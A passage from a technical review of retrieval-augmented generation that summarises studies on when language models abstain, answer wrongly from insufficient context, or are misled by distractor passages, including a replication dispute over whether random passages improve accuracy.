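All five models abstained on at least half of the cases with insufficient context, but gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of those cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 19 of its 21 errors on these cases, while GPT-4o made 8 of its 16. With only 52 cases, a few different answers would change the models' ranking. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them.

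### Whether retrieval makes models abstain less

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often with retrieval than without it. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence and so make it more likely to hallucinate.

These figures do not establish that, because they cover all questions, including those for which retrieval supplied the answer. Gemini's 100% matches the figure for FreshQA, so the three pairs probably come from that dataset, where more than three quarters of the questions had sufficient context. A model behaves as it should when it abstains on a question about current events and then answers it once retrieval supplies the right web page.

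Another model in the study shows why the rates of correct and wrong answers are needed alongside the abstention rate. On MuSiQue, Mistral 7B abstained on 29.8% of questions without retrieval and 11.8% with it. Its wrong answers also fell, from 63.6% to 59.4%, because its correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%. A much newer model, GPT-5.4, followed the same pattern in the test by do Rosario and colleagues. Without retrieval, it abstained on 16.0% of questions and was wrong on about 55%. In OpenAI's RAG system, it abstained on 3.3% and was wrong on about 2%.

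Evidence that retrieval raises hallucination has to come from questions where the search failed. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) cite Joren and colleagues for a rise in wrong answers from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context, but they do not name the model or the dataset. In the breakdowns that Joren and colleagues publish, the rates without retrieval cover every question, while the rates for insufficient context cover only the questions where retrieval fell short. If those questions are also harder, part of such a rise would have appeared even with no passages in the prompt.

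### Correct answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues found that, across their three larger datasets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. They attribute most of this to knowledge the models had learned in training. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered 48.0% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set built on Wikipedia, without any retrieval.

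Some other correct answers were guesses on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. Some contexts supplied one fact the model needed, and it filled in the rest from memory. For example, one passage listed the actresses in a film but not the television role that the question asked about. Other contexts cleared up an ambiguity in the question. In some cases, the automatic rater mistakenly marked a wrong answer as correct.

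A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. To decide when to abstain, Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the answering model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. FLAMe, a smaller model than Gemini, assigns the label by reading the context in pieces and labeling the whole context sufficient if any piece is. To get the estimate from open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were correct. For the commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much, they asked once for the two most likely answers and their probabilities.

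A logistic regression predicts the risk of hallucination from the two signals, and the system abstains when the risk passes a threshold. The operator sets this threshold to balance coverage (the share of questions answered) against selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are correct). A hospital might accept low coverage in return for few errors.

Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised selective accuracy by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using confidence alone. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. There was no gain for Gemma on MuSiQue, where its overall accuracy was only 18.4% and the sufficiency label had no weight in the regression.

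Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answers to 400 of them that had insufficient context with "I don't know". The trained model abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a summary of the study, instead recommends measures outside the model: checking that the context is sufficient before generation, retrieving more or reranking, and tuning a threshold for abstention.

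### Evidence that almost answers the question

Insufficient context is hardest to notice when it contains part of what the question needs. Chen and colleagues tested 12 open models, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, on 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence still got an answer. The table shows results for six of the models.

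| Model | Answered, evidence insufficient | Answered, evidence sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 81.7% |

The gap between the columns shows how well a model distinguishes passages that contain the answer from passages that lack it. SmolLM2 has almost no gap and answers everything. Qwen3-14B's rate in the first column is nearly as low as Phi-4's, but the model also refuses more than a quarter of the questions it could answer from the passages. These rates count correct answers as well as wrong ones, so they are upper limits on *w*<sub>miss</sub>.

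Chen and colleagues warn that the way researchers build such tests can reveal which cases lack the answer. Suppose the question is "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" and one passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director while another gives his year of birth. A tester can delete the second passage, replace it with one about an award the film won in 2019, or keep both passages and ask where he was born instead. Deletion leaves fewer passages, so a program that only counts passages can spot the insufficient case. Replacement can also leave a clue, because the new passage often shares fewer words with the question.

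These shortcuts can be very effective. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, the share of the question's words found in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was only 0.573 against unanswerable questions that people wrote about the same passage. On the IIRC dataset, the number of passages alone scored 0.891. An abstention test that pairs questions with unrelated text may therefore measure little more than whether a model can detect a change of subject.

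Adding the same 20 passages to both sides removed only some of these shortcuts. In HotpotQA, the score for coverage of the question's words fell from 0.941 to 0.510, but a classifier given only the passages still scored 0.743. Chen and colleagues therefore report results for each kind of test separately and do not claim that their data are free of such shortcuts.

### Detecting the gap before the model answers

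Chen and colleagues also built a detector, RINSE, that scores the evidence before the language model runs. It adds up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains a possible answer, and whether the internal state of a small language model that reads the best five passages together resembles its state when evidence is sufficient. They measured how often a detector scores the sufficient version of a case higher than the insufficient one, counting ties as half.

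RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, against 0.746 for the best earlier method. GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 0.784 using the instructions that Joren and colleagues wrote for their rater. The comparison somewhat favours RINSE, because GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no labels and so tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs. On passages returned by real retrievers, the two were nearly level, at 0.813 and 0.800. RINSE scored lowest, at 0.684, on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions reuse the passage's vocabulary.

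The tests also cast doubt on a model's confidence as a signal. The questions in NeoQA are about invented news events, so no model can know the answers from training. On these questions, four methods that first generate an answer and then estimate confidence in it scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than guessing. They used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But models can't know the contents of a company's private documents from training either, and the selective-answering method depends partly on confidence.

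RINSE, used as a gate in front of the 12 models, lowered the average share of questions answered from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. At these rates, the gate blocks more unsupported answers than supported ones only if more than about 38% of questions lack sufficient evidence. If better search brings a system below that share, it would need a stricter detector or a reason to regard an unsupported answer as much worse than a refusal.

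### Canary questions in commercial systems

The canary method of do Rosario and colleagues applies the same idea to finished products, whose internals a tester can't change. A canary is a question that the system's documents can't answer, so any answer, even a correct one, is a grounding violation.

This test used the 18 unanswerable questions mentioned earlier. The researchers had collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions, and 18 of the documents turned out not to state the answer. The table gives the results for all three systems, with the shares of wrong answers calculated from the researchers' counts.

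| System | Answered (violation) | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini, with Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 61.1% | 37.0% |

Gemini differed from the other two systems by far more than chance would explain, but 18 questions are too few to distinguish CustomGPT.ai from OpenAI. OpenAI's and Google's systems were told to decline if the documents lacked the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's platform did not accept such an instruction. Gemini answered almost every canary question despite being told to decline, though its reasoning was set to the minimum.

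Do Rosario and colleagues suggest that the systems follow different policies when the search finds little. Outside the canaries, CustomGPT.ai abstained 289 times, and in 258 of these cases its search had returned no sources. Google's search attached passages to practically every request, and Gemini almost always answered. An empty result is an obvious reason to abstain, whereas a model that always receives passages has to detect when they don't help. The comparison can't show that this explains the difference in abstention, because the systems also differ in their models, prompts and search methods.

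*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of abstention in RAG, is a larger test of recent models. With five passages in the prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on 63% to 76% of unanswerable questions, depending on the search method, and Gemini 3 Flash on 73% to 79%. Rewriting the query and reranking the results raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 74.6% to 76.4% but lowered its correct abstention from 72.0% to 63.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had its highest rate of correct abstention and its lowest accuracy with plain keyword search.

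Each question in *DeclineCraft* opens with a short scenario about a player. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the average rate of correct abstention across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with an increase for every model. The models attempted answerable questions about as often as before. With the scenarios included, retrieval returned a passage used to write the scenario for 71.3% of unanswerable questions, so related but unhelpful text may have encouraged the models to answer. But the models also read the scenario itself, and the test does not separate its direct effect from that of the passages.

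### Separating a missing answer from a misleading passage

Measuring the effect of irrelevant passages requires asking the same questions without passages. If *w*<sub>0</sub> is the rate of wrong answers without passages, the passages' contribution is *w*<sub>miss</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>. Adding documents usually changes the instructions too, so a set of harmless passages is a useful second comparison.

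*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tests Qwen-2.5-7B on questions in Chinese, first without passages and then with ten irrelevant passages that a search and a reranker had picked to be difficult. The shares of correct and wrong answers can be calculated from the reported precision and refusal rates.

| Prompt | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 40.0% | 2.7% | 57.3% |
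| Ten irrelevant passages | 10.7% | 36.3% | 53.0% |

Here retrieval made the model abstain more, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found across all their questions. With irrelevant passages, the number of correct answers fell by almost three quarters, but the number of wrong answers also fell slightly. The drop in accuracy therefore came from abstentions, and could be mistaken for a great deal of hallucination if only accuracy were reported. About half of the abstentions were on questions the model should have been able to answer from memory.

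Among the answers the models did give, precision fell on questions they could answer well from memory and rose on those they could barely answer from memory. Some wrong answers may therefore be new, even though the overall rate did not rise. If a system is supposed to use only its documents, the refusals are also correct, even when the model could answer from memory.

Setiawan gave three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, five highly ranked passages that lacked the answer and explicitly told them to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions. Setiawan then replaced one of the five with the gold passage, altered to support a wrong answer. The models answered 41.6% of the questions on average, with a range of 13.6% to 74.3% across models and datasets. Since the questions, the instruction and the number of passages stayed the same, the altered passage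 must have caused the rise.

The 1% is surprisingly low compared with the 40% or more that Chen and colleagues measured, and with the high distracting effects that many retrieved passages had on the same Llama model. The reply format may explain part of the difference. Setiawan's models had to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain" before they could write anything else, and even without the instruction to abstain, two of the three answered fewer than 4% of the questions. Chen and colleagues also kept much of the genuine evidence in many of their cases, which makes it harder to notice that something is missing.

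A passage can also encourage a model to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) labels retrieved documents by whether they give a reason to abstain, such as a statement that no records exist, and adds documents of this kind to the collection. Passages without the answer can therefore encourage abstention, have little effect, or supply a specific wrong answer, and *w*<sub>miss</sub> depends on the mix of these that a search returns.

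Setiawan's altered passages are more extreme than most natural distractors because they directly state a false answer to the question. The models had been told to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. When they answered anyway, 63% of their answers repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the context did contain enough information. A check for sufficient context would therefore accept these passages, because it tests whether the text supports an answer and not whether that answer is true.

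## Experiments that add irrelevant passages beside the right one

*w*<sub>hit</sub> is the rate of wrong answers when the search has found the gold passage. To measure how irrelevant text affects this rate, researchers put the gold passage in every prompt and vary only the text beside it. The hit rate is then 100% and the questions are the same in every condition, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a harder mix of questions, as it can when a live system retrieves more passages.

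Most of these experiments measure only accuracy, so they don't separate wrong answers from needless refusals. If a distractor makes the model abstain less often, wrong answers rise by more than accuracy falls.

### One distractor, then many

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, used 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers in Wikipedia. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. As distractors, they used the passages that the Contriever retriever scored highest among those without the answer. They prompted the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and limited its output to 15 tokens. A reply counted as correct if it contained one of the accepted answers word for word.

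The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, by the position of the gold passage. The question always came at the end of the prompt.

| Distractors | Gold passage first | Gold passage in the middle | Gold passage last, next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 45.9% | – | 42.8% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 28.6% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 25.4% | 21.8% | 37.2% |
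| 18 | 23.5% | 18.0% | 37.8% |

With the gold passage next to the question, the first distractor caused most of the drop, and accuracy then leveled off near 38%. With the gold passage first, accuracy fell much further, probably because the model also makes poor use of text far from the question. Without any passages, Llama-2-7B answered 11.2% of the questions correctly, less than with even the worst of these prompts.

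Taking the distractors from a better retriever did not improve accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues repeated part of the test with distractors from ADORE, a retriever trained to reject difficult irrelevant passages. With four of these distractors in the prompt and the gold passage next to the question, accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 38.0% for Contriever's distractors.

The results call for caution because the models often failed even without distractors. With only the gold passage in the prompt, Llama-2-7B failed 44% of the time, and MPT, another model of seven billion parameters, failed 79% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and the gold passage says that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. The model answered "Han Solo" both with the gold passage alone and with two added distractors about Solo and the ship. Something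 other than distraction was lowering these scores, and it became central to the later dispute over random passages.

### Hard and weak distractors

Amiraz and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and graded the distractors by strength. They called a passage hard if its distracting effect was above 0.8, meaning that the model nearly always answered when it saw only that passage, and weak if the effect was below 0.2. They put one of these passages beside the gold passage, in both orders, and averaged accuracy on Natural Questions.

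| Model | Gold passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss to the hard distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% | 11.5 |
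| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% | 8.7 |

All seven models started near 80%, so these losses are easier to interpret than the 2024 losses. A weak distractor lowered scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. Being larger helped models only to a limited extent. The three smallest lost about 11 points each, but Llama-3.3-70B lost nearly as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters.

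A passage's difficulty grade depends on the model, which complicates that comparison. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, for example, was hard for the three smallest models but not for the other four. Llama-3.3-70B usually abstains, so a passage that misled it enough to score above 0.8 may be more deceptive than one that counts as hard for a small model. The hard passages were also selected from a pool that included machine-written text, and the losses they caused are larger than an average distractor would cause.

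In the invented error budget, going from 3 to 10 passages helped only if *w*<sub>hit</sub> rose by less than 2.8 points. If all the points that Llama-3.3-70B lost when one hard distractor was added were wrong answers, the rise would be about twice that.

Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, used the same grading to test precision as a metric. Every prompt held one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, so precision was always 20%, and only the kind of irrelevant passage changed. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 87.8% of the questions correctly with four weak distractors and 78.7% with four hard ones. This 9.1-point drop was the largest among the six models tested. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 90.3% to 83.5%, and Gemma-3-4B had the smallest drop, 5.1 points.

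Hit rate, recall, MRR and nDCG are also the same for both prompts if the relevant passage has the same rank. A team could therefore noticeably improve or damage its system without changing any of these scores.

For the four models in both studies, the gap between weak and hard distractors averaged 6.4 points with one distractor and 7.2 points with four, so the harm from hard distractors did not grow in proportion to their number. This comparison is rough because Amiraz and colleagues judged answers by matching text, while Trappolini and colleagues used a language model.

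### How the damage grows with the number of distractors

Adding passages also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) separated the two effects in *The First Drop of Ink* by keeping the length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and changing only the mix of passages. Each prompt held the gold passage and many others in random order. Some were hard distractors from a keyword search of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini had removed any that contained the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or filler text that repeats sentences such as "The grass is green."

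Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from 0% to 10%, then much more slowly up to 100%. Gao and colleagues measured this by dividing the accuracy lost over the first 10% by the total accuracy lost, a ratio that would be 0.1 if the decline were steady. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with filler making up the rest of the text, the ratio was 0.58. Most combinations of model, dataset and length showed the same pattern, though in a few the first 10% did no harm.

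Each passage was about 100 to 150 tokens long, so a prompt of 128,000 tokens held roughly a thousand of them, and "the first 10%" comes to about a hundred distractors. The experiment therefore describes agents and research tools that collect very long contexts better than a system with ten passages. In such long contexts, cutting the distractors from half of the text to a fifth would recover little accuracy, because the curve is flat in that range.

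Gao and colleagues also checked how well text matching scores answers. On HotpotQA, it wrongly rejected 36 of 200 replies, for instance because a reply said "three" and the reference said "3". Gao's team used a language model as judge instead. Cuconasu's and Amiraz's teams relied on text matching, so their accuracy figures are probably somewhat too low throughout.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) derives a curve of similar shape from a theory of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its prompt. If *N* is the number of distractors, the predicted accuracy is:

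*A*(*N*) ≈ *a*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>0</sub>) × *q*<sup>*N*</sup>

Here *a*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy of a chance guess, and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. Each further distractor multiplies the part of accuracy above chance by *q*, so the early ones reduce accuracy the most. In the paper's test, GPT-4o read a text with one true fact and several distractor sentences, each stating a different value in the same wording. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors increased, in line with the theory, but the fit is weak evidence for the formula because there were only 10 trials per condition.

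The researchers read every wrong reply, and each one gave a decoy value from the prompt. None was a refusal or an invented value. Ru and colleagues would class these errors as noise sensitivity, not hallucination. The decoys were closer to the true fact than most passages that a search returns, which makes a model more likely to confuse the two than to abstain.

### Whole documents and similar records

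Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, applied the design to whole documents and newer models. They used 270 questions that people had written about 85 long PDFs. Each prompt contained the source document, alone or with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each. To find distractors, they searched for documents on the same topic, had language models reject any that seemed to contain the answer, and checked the rest by hand. As random documents, they used distractors from other questions, so that the two kinds were similar in origin and length.

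| Documents beside the source | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Two random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Two on the same topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Four random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Four on the same topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Adding two documents on the same topic lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than adding two random ones, and adding four lowered it by 4.1 points more. Over both sizes together, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.016). The fall from 76.3% to 70.7% amounts to 15 questions. Grok-4.3 lost 6.2 points with four documents on the same topic, but also 3.7 with four random ones. Gemini-3.5-flash's accuracy hardly changed.

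Luo and colleagues describe the result as directional. They ran each condition once, and the prompts with documents on the same topic were longer than those with random documents, by about 11% with two documents and 6% with four. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.6 because of the cost. The prompt allowed the reply "Not answerable", and the judge marked refusals as wrong, so the lost points in the table could be either errors or refusals.

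Luo and colleagues found smaller effects than Amiraz and colleagues did. Newer models may resist distraction better, but Luo and colleagues also chose their distractors by topic, without testing whether the passages misled a model.

Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports on a test by the company Seekr that placed similar statements from other years beside the correct US Treasury financial statement. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 85.0% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 92.5% to 87.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. The test had only 80 questions, so Llama answered eight fewer correctly and Qwen four fewer.

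### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they might notice that a passage is about the wrong thing. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them by adding a distractor to the normal input of 11 benchmarks, three of which cover RAG. The random condition added an unrelated document. For the hard condition, a language model wrote a misleading text for each question, and the researchers filtered out texts that might help. The table shows how three of the larger models scored on the RAG benchmarks.

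| Model | Benchmark | Normal input | With a random document | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | SealQA | 65.6% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | MuSiQue | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | SealQA | 60.4% | 51.2% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MultihopRAG | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MuSiQue | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |
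| gpt-oss-120b | SealQA | 60.4% | 53.4% | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MuSiQue | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |

Some of these losses are far larger than any in the studies above. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 50 points on two benchmarks but under two points on SealQA, where gpt-oss-120b lost 23. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on MultihopRAG with a random document than with a hard distractor, which is difficult to explain by how much the text resembles the question. Because the results vary so much, an average over models or benchmarks would be a poor guide to how any particular system performs.

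The headline drop of "up to 80%" is relative, and it is for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average over all 11 benchmarks fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. Here the low score came from a test of tool use in retail, where the model fell from 10.2% to 0.8%.

Lee and colleagues found that accuracy with distractors declined as the models' reasoning grew longer, though this may be partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised scores on normal inputs but lowered them when distractors were present. The researchers attribute the lower scores to models accepting what their tools return and to early mistakes carrying over into later steps.

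*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested models on questions that need several documents, with and without distractors added to the gold documents. On MuSiQue, distractors lowered the accuracy of every model, including the reasoning model Qwen3-8B-Think. Ministral-8B lost 7.7% when the gold documents were at the beginning of the prompt and 11.0% when they were in the middle. Qwen3-8B-Think also seemed to benefit from distractors at times, and the paper suggests that they may have led it to check its sources more rigorously. When the researchers removed the gold documents as a control, accuracy fell almost to zero and most of the models replied that the question was unanswerable, so they had been getting their answers from the documents rather than from memory.

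### Do random passages help?

Random passages have produced the most contradictory results. Cuconasu and colleagues expected them to do some harm, but found that they could raise accuracy. With the gold passage next to the question, adding 14 random passages raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 56.4% to 58.6%, and adding four raised MPT's from 21.5% to 29.3%. If this effect were general, low precision would be harmless, or even desirable, as long as the extra passages were unrelated to the question.

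The gains depended on the set-up. A single random passage lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy to 48.6%, and the gain appeared only after several more were added. With the gold passage first and 14 random passages between it and the question, accuracy was 35.3%. Falcon-7B did not gain in any arrangement.

The paper's best-known figure, an improvement of up to 35%, comes from a different experiment, in which the prompt was not guaranteed to contain the gold passage. Llama-2-7B received the top four passages from Contriever, which included the answer for about 48% of the questions, and answered 18.7% of the questions correctly. Adding 15 random passages before those four raised accuracy to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 points, or 35% in relative terms. Reddit posts and strings of random words raised accuracy slightly more than random Wikipedia passages did. Cuconasu and colleagues advised developers to retrieve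 a few passages, three to five for the questions they had tested, and to fill the rest of the prompt with random ones. Their tentative explanation was that a model's attention may become too concentrated when the prompt is short.

*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) found a similar benefit from meaningless sentences. On a benchmark called RGB, these sentences raised the average accuracy of eight models by 7.5 points when the prompt had no other noise, and by 8.7 to 8.9 points at two higher levels of noise. Most of the 7.5-point gain came from Llama-2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%. The other seven models started between 76% and 81% and gained 2.4 points on average, so the large gain again came from a model that had been failing on most questions.

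#### A failed replication

*Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (Leto, Bhati and colleagues, 2024) reports tests for the effect with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B that did not find it. The tests used ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with five gold passages each, and measured the share of expected short answers that appeared in the reply. The researchers ranked the collection by similarity to the question, divided it into ten bands, and added five passages from one band at a time to the gold passages. Mistral-7B scored 50.7% with the gold passages alone and between 39.7% and 43.5% with the added passages, with no clear trend from the most similar band to the least similar.

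Their results didn't match the other half of the 2024 study either. Mistral-7B scored 49.9% when the added passages were the fifth to tenth closest to the question, and 49.2% when they were the 95th to 100th closest. Both scores are within the margin of error of the gold-only score, so passages from the top of the ranking did less harm than unrelated ones. One possible reason is that an ambiguous question has several expected answers, and its closest passages may contain some of them even without a gold label. Kochergin and Konovalov found many such unlabelled passages in their data.

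The experiment also differed from the original in the order of the passages. Leto and colleagues put the extra passages after the gold ones, which left the gold passages farthest from the question. In the original 2024 experiment, Llama-2-7B also lost accuracy in that arrangement, and it gained only when the gold passage was next to the question. The appendix by Leto and colleagues gives two contradictory descriptions of the order used in their own test of Llama-2-7B. The replication shows that random passages don't help in general, but it doesn't settle whether the original gain was real.

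#### Where the gain came from

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, began by reproducing the effect. With the original prompt, the original 15-token limit and the gold passage next to the question, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 56.5% to 58.7% when 14 random passages were added, almost exactly as in the original study. They then changed the set-up one part after another.

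The original study had compressed its models to 4-bit numbers to save memory. Mazuryk and colleagues ran them at higher numerical precision and concluded that compression was not the main cause of the gain from random passages. MPT still improved, from 17.5% to as much as 28.1%. But in their main results at higher precision, Llama-2-7B hardly improved, scoring 60.9% with the gold passage alone and 61.0% with 14 random passages added.

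They next gave the original prompt to four newer models. Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all did best with the gold passage alone. Llama-3-8B seemed to benefit from random passages. Its accuracy rose from 14.6% with the gold passage alone to 68.7% with 12 random ones added. The researchers read its replies and found that 73.6% consisted of placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". The model was continuing the instruction as if it were a form to fill in, and 98.5% of these replies counted as wrong. Adding random passages made this happen less often.

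The original prompt had also been plain text, without the markers that show a chat model where an instruction begins and ends. Adding them raised Llama-3-8B's score to 67.5% with the gold passage alone, but the model reached only 35.2% when 14 random passages were included. Many replies began with a phrase such as "The answer can be found in Document" and hit the 15-token limit before reaching the answer. When Mazuryk and colleagues raised the limit to 100 tokens, the model scored 77.7% with the gold passage alone and 80.8% with the random passages included.

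Llama-2-7B still appeared to gain from random passages at that point, scoring 54.7% with the gold passage alone and 68.9% with 14 random ones added. The remaining cause was the instruction to reply "NO-RES" if no document held the answer. When the model had only the gold passage, that string appeared in 51.7% of the replies scored as wrong. Some of these were refusals, some were wrong answers, and some were right answers that the scoring missed. For example, when asked who the Yellow Rose of Texas was named after, a model replied "Emily Morgan" and then "NO-RES". The gold passage gives Emily Morgan as another name for Emily D. West, but the list of accepted answers included only "Emily D. West".

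The final prompt dropped the five-token instruction and the "NO-RES" option. The table compares it with the original set-up, with the gold passage next to the question in both cases.

| Model | Original set-up, gold alone | Original set-up, 14 random passages | Revised set-up, gold alone | Revised set-up, 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
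| Mistral-7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

In the revised set-up, every model did better than before, and none gained from 14 random passages. The passages lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points, less than most of the losses that Amiraz and colleagues measured for a single hard distractor. The 2024 gains with the gold passage present therefore came mostly from making up for faults in the prompt and the length limit. Those faults lowered scores most when the prompt was short.

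Mazuryk and colleagues reran only the experiment with a guaranteed gold passage in the revised set-up. They reproduced the 35% gain with retrieved passages under the original conditions but did not test it under the new ones, though the original experiment had the same faults. They also did not repeat the distractor experiment with the better prompt. Malformed and cut-off replies may therefore account for part of Llama-2-7B's drop from 56.4% to 42.8% with one distractor in 2024, and the losses measured by Amiraz and colleagues are a better guide to the size of the harm.

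The revised prompt is less useful for studying hallucination because it no longer invites the model to abstain. Mazuryk and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for a short answer and offered the reply "Unsure about answer". Given only the gold passage, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.1% with this prompt and 87.1% without the option. Needless refusals probably explain some of the difference, although the rest of the wording also changed. With this prompt, adding 14 random passages again had mixed effects, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.2 points and lowering Llama-2-7B's by 5.0.

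## Tests with real retrievers as the number of passages grows

In a working system, the gold passage may not be in the prompt. The retriever returns the passages, and developers mainly set *k*, the number it returns. In a depth sweep, researchers run the same questions at several values of *k* and score the answers at each, which shows the net effect of finding the gold passage more often and adding more irrelevant text.

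### Answers that peaked at three passages

Muthyam took 500 questions from SQuAD and split a collection of 20,958 paragraphs into non-overlapping passages of 80, 100, 120 or 140 tokens. A small embedding model retrieved the top two to five passages for each question, and FLAN-T5-base, a small language model from Google, then gave a short answer or replied "NOT_FOUND". Each row of the table averages eight runs, covering the four passage lengths with and without reranking. Exact match is the share of replies identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

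| *k* | Hit rate | Answer present in the prompt | Exact match | F1 | Average prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 51.0% | 242 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 54.0% | 341 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 47.4% | 425 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 42.6% | 470 |

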